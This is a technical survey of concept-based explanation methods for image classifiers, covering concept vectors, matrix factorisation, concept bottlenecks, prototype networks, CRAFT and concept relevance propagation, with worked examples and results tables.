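A classifier's weights are chosen to separate two groups. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that these weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the concept changes the features, because they also respond to signals unrelated to the concept (distractors).

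Suppose feature vectors have two entries, a sofa in the image adds (1, 0) to the vector, and lamplight adds (2, 2). Suppose also that lamplight is equally common in images with and without a sofa.

| Scene | Feature vector | Dot product with (1, −1) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Lamplight | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Sofa and lamplight | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |

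The vector (1, −1) detects sofas perfectly. Sofas have no effect on the second number, but the vector's second entry is −1 because subtracting that number removes the lamplight from the first. The sofa direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees from (1, −1).

This matters when we split a class score into concept contributions. Suppose the class "cinema" has the weights (0, −1), so lamplight lowers its score and sofas don't affect it. If we scale (1, −1) to length 1 and decompose the class weights as IBD does, "sofa" gets a coefficient of about 0.71. A sofa without lamplight then contributes 0.5 to "cinema", although the class score there is 0. The residual of −0.5 brings the sum back to 0, so the total doesn't reveal the mistake. With (1, 0) as the concept vector, the coefficient and the contribution are both correctly 0.

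IBD's vectors are classifier weights, so they can have this error. IBD trains on difficult negatives, which makes its detectors more specific but may also give them more distractors to cancel.

But (1, 0) would make a poor presence map, because it responds more strongly to lamplight alone than to a sofa alone. A contribution map really needs both vectors: a detector $v$ to measure how much of the concept a location contains, and a signal direction $s$ to measure what the concept does to the class score. If we scale $v$ so that $v\cdot s=1$, the contribution at a location is

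$$(v\cdot a_{ij})\,(w_c\cdot s).$$

Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based CAVs, which model only the concept's signal. According to De Santis and colleagues, a pattern-based CAV is mathematically equivalent to the difference between the mean feature vectors with and without the concept. In the example, the mean feature vector is (2, 1) with a sofa and (1, 1) without one, so the difference is (1, 0), which is the sofa's direction.

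This works only if the distractor is equally common in both groups. If every sofa photograph had lamplight, the difference would be (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), which mixes sofa with lamplight. To avoid this, one can choose negative examples with similar surroundings, such as living rooms without sofas, instead of random photographs.

### Visual-TCAV's concept map and attribution number

The map in Visual-TCAV is a presence map:

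$$M(i,j)=\max(0,\ p\cdot a_{ij}).$$

De Santis and colleagues fix the heatmap's colour scale in advance, using the concept's example images to set the upper limit and the negative images to set the lower one. A photograph without the concept should therefore get a nearly blank map.

A separate number measures how much the concept matters for a class. The method applies integrated gradients to the feature map, with a map of zeros as the baseline. It keeps the positive attributions and scales them so that their sum, between 0 and 1, compares the rise in this class's score with the largest rise for any class. If $g_{ij}$ holds the scaled attributions at a location, the number is

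$$A=\sum_{i,j}\hat M(i,j)\;\hat p\cdot g_{ij},$$

where $\hat M$ is the map on its fixed scale, and $\hat p$ is the concept vector with its negative entries set to zero and its largest entry scaled to 1. Evidence for the class therefore counts towards a concept if it comes from units that respond to the concept, at locations where the concept is present.

One unit can respond to both "car" and "wheel", in which case its evidence counts towards both. De Santis and colleagues therefore warn against adding up the numbers for different concepts. Their method has no residual, but it works at any convolutional layer. In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the method attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to "spotted".

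To test the attribution numbers, the researchers trained five small networks to tell cucumbers, taxis and zebras apart. For four of the networks, between 25% and 100% of the training images carried a tag, which was a letter in a coloured square, with a different letter for each class. The researchers then put the wrong tags on test images. If a network's accuracy fell, it must have relied on the tags. The attribution numbers largely matched the results of this test, while TCAV gave high scores to both tags and objects in the networks trained with tags.

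The network trained only on tagged images labelled any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" almost no importance, but it couldn't show that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags, because it keeps only positive attributions for concepts that are present.

De Santis and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a language model that can read images, whether an explanation pointed to the tag or the object. It judged 120 explanations per method and was right for 98.33% of those from Visual-TCAV, 71.67% from Grad-CAM and 65.83% from integrated gradients. But for Visual-TCAV it saw a map and attribution numbers for each of the two concepts, while for the other methods it saw a single unlabelled map. The test therefore shows that Visual-TCAV's explanations are easy to read when the numbers are right, but it is weaker evidence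 of how often the numbers are right.

The method needs few examples. For "striped" and "steeple" in one network, cutting the example sets from 120 and 75 images to 30 changed the average attribution by less than 0.01.

### Factorising the feature maps

Example images help only if the user already knows which concepts to look for. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for recurring patterns instead. One takes images of a class and stacks the feature vectors from all their locations as the rows of a matrix $A$. NMF then approximates this matrix by the product of two smaller ones:

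$$A\approx UW^{\top},\qquad U\ge 0,\quad W\ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and the matching column of $U$ contains the amount of that concept at each location. The entries for one image, arranged as a grid, form a presence map. The method suits many networks because their last feature map has no negative values. The parts can only add up, so one concept can't cancel another.

If the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, one can also compute a contribution map, which shows where concept $k$ affects the score for class $c$. The map is the amount of concept $k$ at each location multiplied by $w_c\cdot W_k$, where $w_c$ is the linear layer's weight vector for class $c$ and $W_k$ is the concept's vector. A residual contains whatever the approximation misses.

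Several factorisations can fit the same feature vectors equally well. Suppose two locations have the feature vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). With the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), both locations contain both concepts. With (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the concept vectors, each location contains only one concept. Both factorisations are exact and non-negative, but they give different maps. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *TraNCE* that non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from random values and gives different factors on every run. One can rerun it several times and keep the factors that recur.

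Akpudo and colleagues also object that NMF assumes features are simple sums of concepts, and they use a nonlinear neural network instead. This objection seems weaker at the last feature map because, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out, the rest of the network can separate only linear structures when only linear steps follow.

The factors also have no names, so a person has to look at the maps and decide what each one represents. The answer may vary between images. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, one factor for "electric guitar" could mark the body in one photograph and the fretboard in another.

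### Concepts with several dimensions

A single direction may not fully capture a concept such as "dog's head", which looks different from the front and from the side. In multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues represent each concept as a subspace spanned by several directions.

The method first collects feature vectors from many images and expresses each one as a combination of as few others as possible. Vectors that can rebuild each other this way probably lie in the same subspace, so the algorithm groups them. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which each group varies most, and these become the group's basis vectors. A final subspace contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts, so the parts of a feature vector always add up to the whole.

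To measure how much of a class the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues use a completeness score:

$$\eta=1-\frac{\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert w_c\rVert^2},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of the class weights in that last subspace. This is a share of squared length, which, as with IBD's residual, can differ from the share of the class score.

For a ResNet50 and ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach 0.5, while principal component analysis alone, which gives one direction per concept, needed 146.7. Five maps are few enough for a person to look through, unlike 147. However, each MCD concept is more complicated, with 44.2 dimensions on average, so together the concepts used about 212 directions, more than principal component analysis did. By comparison, 212 random directions in this network's 2,048-dimensional feature space would cover about a tenth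 of the squared length.

The number of concepts needed also depends on how the network was trained. With five concepts for "beach wagon", a ResNet50 with its original weights reached a completeness of 0.89, while the same architecture with a newer training procedure reached only 0.49.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the concepts by removing their regions from images in order of relevance and filling the gaps from the surroundings. The network's accuracy fell faster with MCD than with the clustering methods they compared it with. When they forced the concepts to be at right angles to each other, only one concept per class mattered much, and the maps no longer separated a golden retriever's head from its fur.

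### An orthogonal basis learned without labels

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, argue that concept vectors should be at right angles to each other. If the vectors for "car" and "red" point in partly the same direction, a car's features can activate both detectors, even if the car is white. Concept maps that overlap in this way are called entangled, and they can mislead a reader about what the network detected.

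Their method needs no labels. It relies on the observation that a patch of an image usually shows only a few concepts: if it shows a red car, it shows neither a plane nor the sky. They therefore look for vectors at right angles to each other for which only a few detectors respond at each location. Detector $i$ gives a value $y_i$ between 0 and 1, and the main training objective is to minimise the entropy

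$$-\sum_i h_i\log_2 h_i,\qquad h_i=\frac{y_i}{\sum_k y_k}.$$

If two detectors both give 0.9 and the others give 0, the entropy is 1. If only one detector responds, it is 0.

But the entropy is also 0 if one detector responds with only 0.05 and the rest with 0. A second objective therefore rewards a confident response from the strongest detector, and a third penalises detectors that hardly ever respond. The fourth and last encourages a wide gap between "yes" and "no".

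Each vector has its own threshold, so its presence map can show where its concept is detected. Naming the vectors still requires either a labelled dataset such as Broden or a person to inspect the patches with the strongest responses. The learned vectors matched Broden's outlines better than the network's single units did on two measures.

Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that right angles between concept vectors don't suit related concepts, such as "car" and "car wheel". This may explain why the constraint worked badly for Vielhaben and colleagues. A dog's head and its fur probably share many features, and assigning all of these to one concept leaves little for the other. Right angles make more sense for unrelated properties, such as colour and object type.

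### Starting from words

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* introduced language-anchored decomposition in July 2026. This method names the concepts before finding their vectors. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short descriptions, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". The method then draws a small red circle on the photograph at each point of a grid in turn, and CLIP measures how well each marked copy matches each description. This gives a rough map for every description.

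Ordinary NMF learns both $U$ and $W$. This method replaces $U$ with the CLIP maps, written as a matrix $S$, and learns only the concept vectors:

$$\min_{W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-SW^{\top}\rVert^2 .$$

For a new photograph, the method keeps $W$ fixed and calculates how much of each vector each location contains. The final maps therefore come from the classifier's own features, and CLIP only guides the choice of vectors.

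The paper compared the method with ICE, CRAFT and FACE on a ResNet34 and 500 ImageNet classes. ICE and CRAFT use matrix factorisation, and FACE adds a term that keeps the classifier's predictions close to the original. In the table, agreement is the share of images that keep their predicted class when their features are rebuilt from the concepts. Insertion measures how well adding the top concepts restores the prediction, and deletion measures how strongly removing them damages it. Higher values are better in every column.

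| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| Language-anchored | 0.902 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.976 |
| ICE | 0.545 | 0.907 | 0.997 |

FACE did better on deletion here, but the language-anchored method led by 0.954 to 0.863 on retinal photographs. So it adds names with little or no loss of faithfulness, as far as these tests can measure. The tests don't check whether the names are right, and neither does IBD's patch-removal test.

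The percentages next to its maps measure how much each concept contributes to reconstructing the features, not to the class score. A neck that fills much of a guitar photograph can therefore have a large percentage even if it hardly affects the class score.

The word list limits what the method can find, because every description is chosen to fit the class. If a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, the list for "horse" would probably not include it, and the watermark's contribution would be attributed to other words or left unexplained. Adding words may not reduce the error in rebuilding the features by much, since it was 1.477 with 10 concepts, 1.543 with 50 and 1.382 with 100.

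### Vectors learned on the wrong images

Many users take concept vectors from one collection of images and apply them to another. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept differed greatly between two collections. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) measured how applying vectors across collections affects the concepts themselves in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*.

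A post-hoc CBM keeps a trained network unchanged, uses concept vectors to turn its features into concept scores, and trains a new classifier on those scores. For the main test, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They learned the concept vectors from four sets of images: the task's own images, two similar sets, and a set of abstract patterns that shared the concepts but looked very different.

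| | Vectors from task images | Vectors from abstract patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the true direction | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Concept accuracy on the images used for training | 100% | 98% |
| Concept accuracy on the task | 100% | 77% |
| Class accuracy, trained classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Class accuracy, correct rule | 100% | 21% |

The last row replaces the trained classifier with the correct rule from concepts to classes, for example that red, striped and square together mean "red striped square". With the vectors from abstract patterns, this rule was right only 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. The trained classifier still reached 100% because it learned to use the faulty scores. A heatmap labelled "striped" from this model could therefore be wrong even though the model classified every image correctly.

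Even random vectors can give good class accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with random vectors performed about as well as those with the same number of real concepts. A large enough set of random vectors preserves most of the information in the features, and the new classifier can recover it.

Labels from other models caused similar failures. When Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, labelled the concepts, the trained classifier again gave the right answer every time but used the correct rule only 4% of the time. Random mistakes did much less harm. With random errors in 25% of the true labels, concept accuracy on the task was still 98%, because such errors average out. But if a model makes a systematic error, such as labelling every stretch of water "boat", the vector for "boat" will respond to water.

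The vectors learned from randomly wrong labels had high accuracy but a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the true directions. This fits the sofa example, in which an accurate detector pointed away from the concept's direction, though the low similarity may have other causes.

These were simple artificial images, and Grounding DINO had learned from photographs, so the failures may be milder in practice. Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a check that works on any images and needs no concept labels for the task. The check is to train a simple classifier to tell, from the features, which collection an image came from. The easier this is, the less one should trust the vectors on the new images. In their experiments, this measure correlated with the loss in concept accuracy at more than 0.9.

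### What speaks for each choice

| Source of the vectors | What it needs | Map | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Outlined concepts or example images | Presence; also contribution with IBD | Weights also cancel distractors |
| Difference of centroids | About 30 example images, plus negatives | Presence, with a separate attribution number | Includes surroundings that the examples share |
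| NMF | Unlabelled images, usually of one class | Presence; also contribution if the final layers are linear | Unnamed factors that vary between runs |
| MCD | Unlabelled images | Presence; also contribution if the final layers are linear | Broad, unnamed concepts |
| Orthogonal basis | Unlabelled images | Presence | Can't represent closely related concepts well |
| Language-anchored decomposition | Class names, images, a language model and CLIP | Presence | Finds only what is on the word list |

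Classifier weights trained on outlined images are a good choice for locating a familiar object, because they cancel distractors, which helps detection. The classifier also learns from the outlines where the object ends, which it can't learn from whole-image labels.

The difference of centroids is useful for testing a specific suspicion, for example that a network recognises doctors by their stethoscopes. It is quick to collect thirty photographs with stethoscopes and thirty similar ones without. The attribution number then estimates how much the stethoscope matters, but it is not a share of the class score.

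If nobody knows what the network relies on, it is better to start with a method that needs no labels. MCD is the most useful of these when the contributions must add up to the class score, and it produces few enough concepts for a person to inspect. NMF is simpler and gives each concept a single direction, which is easier to compare with a named vector. The orthogonal basis is worth trying when a single set of detectors must serve all classes, especially if the properties occur independently.

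Language-anchored decomposition saves the most work when there are hundreds of classes. The language model took about 15 seconds to propose the words, and fitting a class then took 0.03 seconds. CRAFT took 0.5 seconds and FACE took 2.6, but a person still has to name the concepts they find. It makes sense to run an unlabelled method such as CRAFT or FACE on a few classes as well, since it could reveal a watermark that no word list would mention.

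## Tracing a concept back to the pixels

A concept vector gives one value for each location in the feature map. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, many standard networks end with a grid of 7 by 7 locations. The heatmap is usually drawn by enlarging this grid so that each location covers 32 by 32 pixels. This is quick, but a highlighted square may not lie over the evidence. Finding the evidence requires tracing the concept's score, or its share of the class score, back through the network to the pixels.

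### Why an enlarged map can point to the wrong place

In a deep network, a location's receptive field can cover most of the image, and ordinary training doesn't reward the network for keeping evidence where it appeared in the image. Enlarging a map can therefore highlight the wrong pixels, because it matches each value to the pixels directly beneath it.

Suppose a layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so neighbouring locations are 16 pixels apart, and one of its filters copies the value of the location to its left. Three such layers in a row move a response 48 pixels to the right. If the response came from a bird's beak, the enlarged map would colour whatever is 48 pixels to the right of the beak. Real filters combine several neighbours, so they spread the evidence as well as shifting it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) objects that enlarging the map ignores the architecture. Two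 networks with the same 7 by 7 map get the same heatmap, even if one has much wider receptive fields.

Researchers have measured the problem in prototype networks. ProtoPNet, the best known, learns vectors called prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training image. It compares every prototype with the feature vector at each location of a new image, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and computes the class scores from these values. Each prototype's grid of similarities is a presence map for an unnamed concept. The software enlarges this map and draws a box around the area with the highest similarities to show which part of the image resembles the prototype.

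In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether pixels outside a prototype's highlighted region can change its similarity to the image. For each test image in CUB, they took the most similar prototype and drew a box around the highest 10% of values in its enlarged similarity map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the similarity. If the box contained all the evidence, these changes would not affect the similarity.

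| Network | Drop in highest similarity | Mismatch between old and new box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The mismatch is the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. For ProtoPNet, similarity dropped by only 7.0% when the features came from VGG16 instead of ResNet34, probably because VGG16 has narrower receptive fields. These alterations were designed to do damage, so the figures show how much the outside pixels can matter, which may be more than they do in an ordinary photograph.

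Someone who trains their own network can reduce the effect. When Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in half of the training images, ProtoPNet's drop shrank from 23.7% to 5.0%, and its accuracy rose by about two percentage points.

For an existing network, the alternative is to trace the similarity back to the pixels. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared enlarged maps with two ways of doing this. The first, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and the researchers multiplied the result by the image. The second, prototype relevance propagation (PRP), is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which is explained below. For each method, they kept the most important 2% of pixels, about the area of one location in a 7 by 7 grid. They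 counted a patch as missing the bird if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird's outline.

| Method, for ProtoTree on CUB | Test patches that missed the bird | Similarity during deletion (200 = no effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged map | 51.9% | 190 |
| SmoothGrad times image | 14.5% | 164 |
| PRP | 0.5% | 130 |

A viewer of the enlarged maps would conclude that about half of the matches relied on branches or sky. The overlap figures alone don't disprove this, since a tracing method might highlight birds simply because they have sharp edges. But in Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion test, removing the pixels marked by the enlarged map barely changed the similarity, so the similarity mostly didn't depend on those pixels.

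The gap almost disappeared for a ProtoPNet with ResNet50 features, where 8.8% of the enlarged patches and 8.0% of the PRP patches missed the bird. That network used photographs cropped closely around the bird, so even a badly placed square would usually land on it.

The evidence can also be much smaller than the receptive field. With PRP, removing less than 2% of the image cut the similarity of this ProtoPNet's prototypes by more than 80% on average. The same drop for ProtoTree required removing around 7% of the image.

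### Attributing the concept score

Tracing needs a single number to explain. For a concept with vector $v$, this can be the score at one location, $T=v\cdot a_{ij}$, or the average score over all locations. The score at the strongest location explains one warm square, while the average explains the whole presence map. The gradient of $T$ with respect to pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_p}=\sum_k v_k\,\frac{\partial a_{ijk}}{\partial x_p},$$

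where $k$ runs over the entries of the feature vector. In practice, one runs the image forward to the chosen layer, computes $T$, and starts the backward pass there instead of at the class score. The later layers play no part.

Integrated gradients works the same way, with $T$ in place of the class score. Suppose the sofa score is 4 for a photograph of a living room and 0.5 for the black baseline, so the attributions add up to 3.5. If the pixels of a coffee table receive 3 of this and those of the sofa receive 0.5, the "sofa" detection came mostly from the table, at least relative to that baseline.

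Such a map doesn't involve the class. In the earlier example, "curtain" had a weight of 0 for "living room", but an attribution of the curtain score would still highlight the curtains brightly. One therefore needs a separate measure of how much the concept matters to the decision.

### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extended this approach to concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation. They cut images that the network assigns to a class into crops and factorise the crops' averaged feature vectors. With the resulting concept vectors as the columns of $W$, the concept amounts $u$ for a new image with feature vector $a$ are the solution of

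$$\min_{u\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert a-uW^\top\rVert^2 .$$

An algorithm finds $u$ in many small steps, and differentiating through all of them would take a lot of computation. The pseudoinverse would give a simple formula, but it doesn't enforce the requirement that no amount be negative.

CRAFT uses implicit differentiation instead. The best $u$ must satisfy a set of equations, $F(u,a)=0$, which say that no permitted change would improve the fit. If $a$ changes slightly, $u$ has to change so that the equations still hold. This determines how fast it changes:

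$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

(In the full version, $u$ comes with extra variables for the constraints.)

For example, take two concepts with the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The feature vector (3, 2) contains 1 of the first concept and 2 of the second. For feature vectors $(a_1, a_2)$ near this point, the amounts are $a_1-a_2$ and $a_2$, so raising the second entry by 0.1 lowers the first amount by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. For the feature vector (1, 2), an exact fit would need −1 of the first concept. Amounts can't be negative, so the best fit uses 0 of the first concept and 1.5 of the second. Small changes in the features leave the first amount at 0, so its gradient is zero and its map is blank.

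Multiplying $\partial u/\partial a$ by the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels gives the gradient of each concept amount with respect to each pixel. Any gradient-based attribution method can then use the concept amount as its target. Fel and colleagues drew their maps with Grad-CAM, which computes attributions at a feature map instead of at the pixels, so they still had to enlarge the maps. Combining CRAFT with integrated gradients would avoid the enlargement.

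Since these maps show only what activated a concept, CRAFT measures each concept's importance separately. It multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that it causes, alone or together with other concepts. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the concept supports or opposes the class.

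In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants" after looking at the crops where each was strongest. They suggested that the network had learned the "ski pants" concept from pictures of people clearing snow.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people predict what a model would do. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and an explanation, then guessed its predictions for new images. The table shows their average accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

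| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT's maps clearly helped in the husky task, which used a biased model. By the last session, participants who saw the maps correctly predicted 95.5% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. In the leaves task, the maps added little beyond the concepts alone. In the fox task, where participants had to understand complicated mistakes, none of the methods helped.

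Concepts from late layers can be too broad to understand. CRAFT can split one up by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their features from an earlier layer. To test the result, the researchers showed people five crops and asked them to find the one that came from a different concept. Laypeople found it 61.1% of the time for the original concepts and 67.0% for the narrower ones. Experts improved from 70.2% to 74.8%, but this difference could be due to chance.

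### Layer-wise relevance propagation

An ordinary heatmap explains the class score without singling out the concept, and a map of the concept score leaves out the class. One way to include both is to start at the class score and trace back only the part that passes through the concept. This requires dividing the score at every layer, which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does.

Take a neuron $j$, meaning one unit at one location. It receives inputs $a_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, so input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to the sum $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$. If LRP has already given neuron $j$ the relevance $R_j$, it divides this among the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

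$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The process starts with the class score as the output's relevance and divides it layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. This basic rule keeps the total relevance the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevance values add up to the class score.

### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, added a filter to this rule. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of everything except the chosen concept to zero, and continues to the pixels. If $m_j$ is 1 for neurons that belong to the concept and 0 for all others, the rule at that layer becomes

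$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j .$$

In a convolutional network, Achtibat and colleagues treat each unit, across all its locations, as one concept. Selecting several units in the same layer keeps the relevance that passes through any of them. Selecting units in different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through a selected unit in each layer, for example through "fur" and then through a texture that "fur" depends on.

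Suppose an image has only three pixels, $x=(1,2,1)$, and a network computes two concepts and a class score:

$$A=2x_1+x_2,\qquad B=x_2+3x_3,\qquad S=A+2B .$$

Here $A$ is 4, $B$ is 5 and the class score is 14. LRP first divides the score into 4 for $A$ and 10 for $B$. The first two pixels contribute 2 each to $A$, so each receives half of $A$'s 4. The last two pixels contribute 2 and 3 to $B$, so they receive two fifths and three fifths of $B$'s 10.

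| Map | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score through $A$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Class score through $B$ | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Whole class score | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Score of $A$ alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Score of $B$ alone | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two CRP maps add up to the ordinary LRP map. The LRP map shows that the second and third pixels matter equally, but it doesn't show that the second matters through both concepts. Attributing $B$ alone gives half of its CRP map, because the class score multiplies $B$ by 2. If the class score were $A-2B$ instead, the CRP map for $B$ would be (0, −4, −6), while the attribution of $B$ alone would stay the same.

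In this example, the two kinds of map for $B$ have the same pattern. In a real network, the patterns can differ as well, because the class may depend on the concept more at one location than at another.

### What CRP showed in image classifiers

Concepts can rank differently by total relevance than by the brightness of their maps. For a photograph of a dog, "fur" contributed more to the class score than "eye". The eye looked brighter because its relevance fell on only a few pixels, while the fur's was spread over a large area, so the combined heatmap mainly drew attention to the eye.

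To work out what a unit represents, Achtibat and colleagues look at the images in which it had the highest relevance for a class, cropped to the region that CRP marks. Choosing images by relevance instead of output avoids those in which the unit responds strongly but has no effect on the class. For a bird called the northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, but CRP ranked a dotted pattern on the body as the most relevant concept, ahead of a "red spot" and "black eyes".

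Four units in a VGG16 network responded to buttons or keys, and their presence maps looked partly alike. But for the class "remote control", the two units for round buttons counted in favour and the one for keyboard layouts counted against. For "laptop computer", the pattern was almost reversed. From the presence maps alone, the units would have seemed interchangeable.

In a photograph of a safe, CRP traced part of the class score to a faint watermark. When the researchers switched off the 20 units most relevant to the watermark, the network became less confident but still recognised the safe. They then searched for other classes that relied on one of these units and found watermarked images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. This search covered more of the training data than checking heatmaps one at a time, and it found watermarks that people could easily overlook.

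In September 2022 the researchers tested the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 25 people for each method. The researchers had trained two classifiers, only one of which learned to rely on a black border around the image. Participants had to decide from the explanation whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
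|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they were the most confident. CRP had the best results but the lowest ratings for clarity. Its users also saw example images and several maps, while the others saw one map, so we can't tell from the study how much the CRP maps themselves helped. Although everyone knew which flaw to look for, CRP users wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence.

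### Context biases in detection and segmentation

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) applies CRP to models that locate objects. For an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, CRP starts from the class score of a single box. For a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, it starts with a relevance of 1 at each output pixel assigned to the class being explained. Ordinary heatmaps add little for these models because the heatmaps often look much like the predicted box or outline.

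Splitting the relevance by concept lets researchers check which concepts come from outside the object. Dreyer and colleagues gave each concept a context score, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or outline. They then altered the background with noise or plain colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. If the context scores are right, they should be close to the measured changes.

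| Map used for the context score | Typical difference from measured sensitivity | Correlation across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged or coarse presence map | 0.40 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Coarse relevance map | 0.20 | 0.53–0.71 |
| Relevance traced to the pixels | 0.17 | 0.55–0.80 |

The presence maps did badly mainly because they respond to every object that shows the concept. In a photograph of several giraffes, the map for "spotted skin" covered all of them, although the researchers were explaining the detection of only one. A coarse relevance map, which shows where a concept affects a particular output, halved the typical difference, and tracing the relevance to the pixels brought a further, smaller improvement. However, this test isn't fully independent of the method, because the measured sensitivity relied on LRP relevance.

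Some of the biases were easy to confirm. The detector YOLOv6 used dog concepts to detect frisbees, and in one photograph it missed the frisbee after the researchers painted over the dog. Switching off the dog concepts lowered the frisbee score by an average of only about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one.

The detector relied more on people to find surfboards than on surfboards to find people. In the training data, 97% of images with a surfboard also contained a person, while only 5% of images with a person contained a surfboard. In some photographs, switching off just three background concepts made the detector miss the surfboard.

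These experiments matter more than the heatmaps alone because the researchers used the heatmaps to decide what to change, then changed that supposed evidence and measured the effect.

### How much depends on the propagation rule

LRP has several versions, which can produce different maps for the same network. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, so its output is 1, and the neuron has a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 3 and −2. The $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions, so the inputs receive 1 and 0. The $\gamma$ rule gives positive contributions extra weight. If it doubles them, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. All three results add up to 1, so we can't use the sum to tell which is right.

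The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 10 and −9.9 and a relevance of 1, the inputs would receive 100 and −99. The $\varepsilon$ rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this. If that number is 0.1, the inputs receive 50 and −49.5, which are less extreme but add up to only half of the relevance.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the rules by switching off units in order of relevance and measuring how much the output changed. Higher values are better, but they aren't comparable between models. The last column shows how much concept relevance varied between objects of the same class, and lower values mean steadier explanations.

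| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Variation within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 0.19–0.47 |
| $\gamma$ rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 | 0.28–0.66 |
| $\varepsilon$ rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 | 0.65–1.12 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 | 0.56–0.98 |
| Average output | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.21–0.77 |

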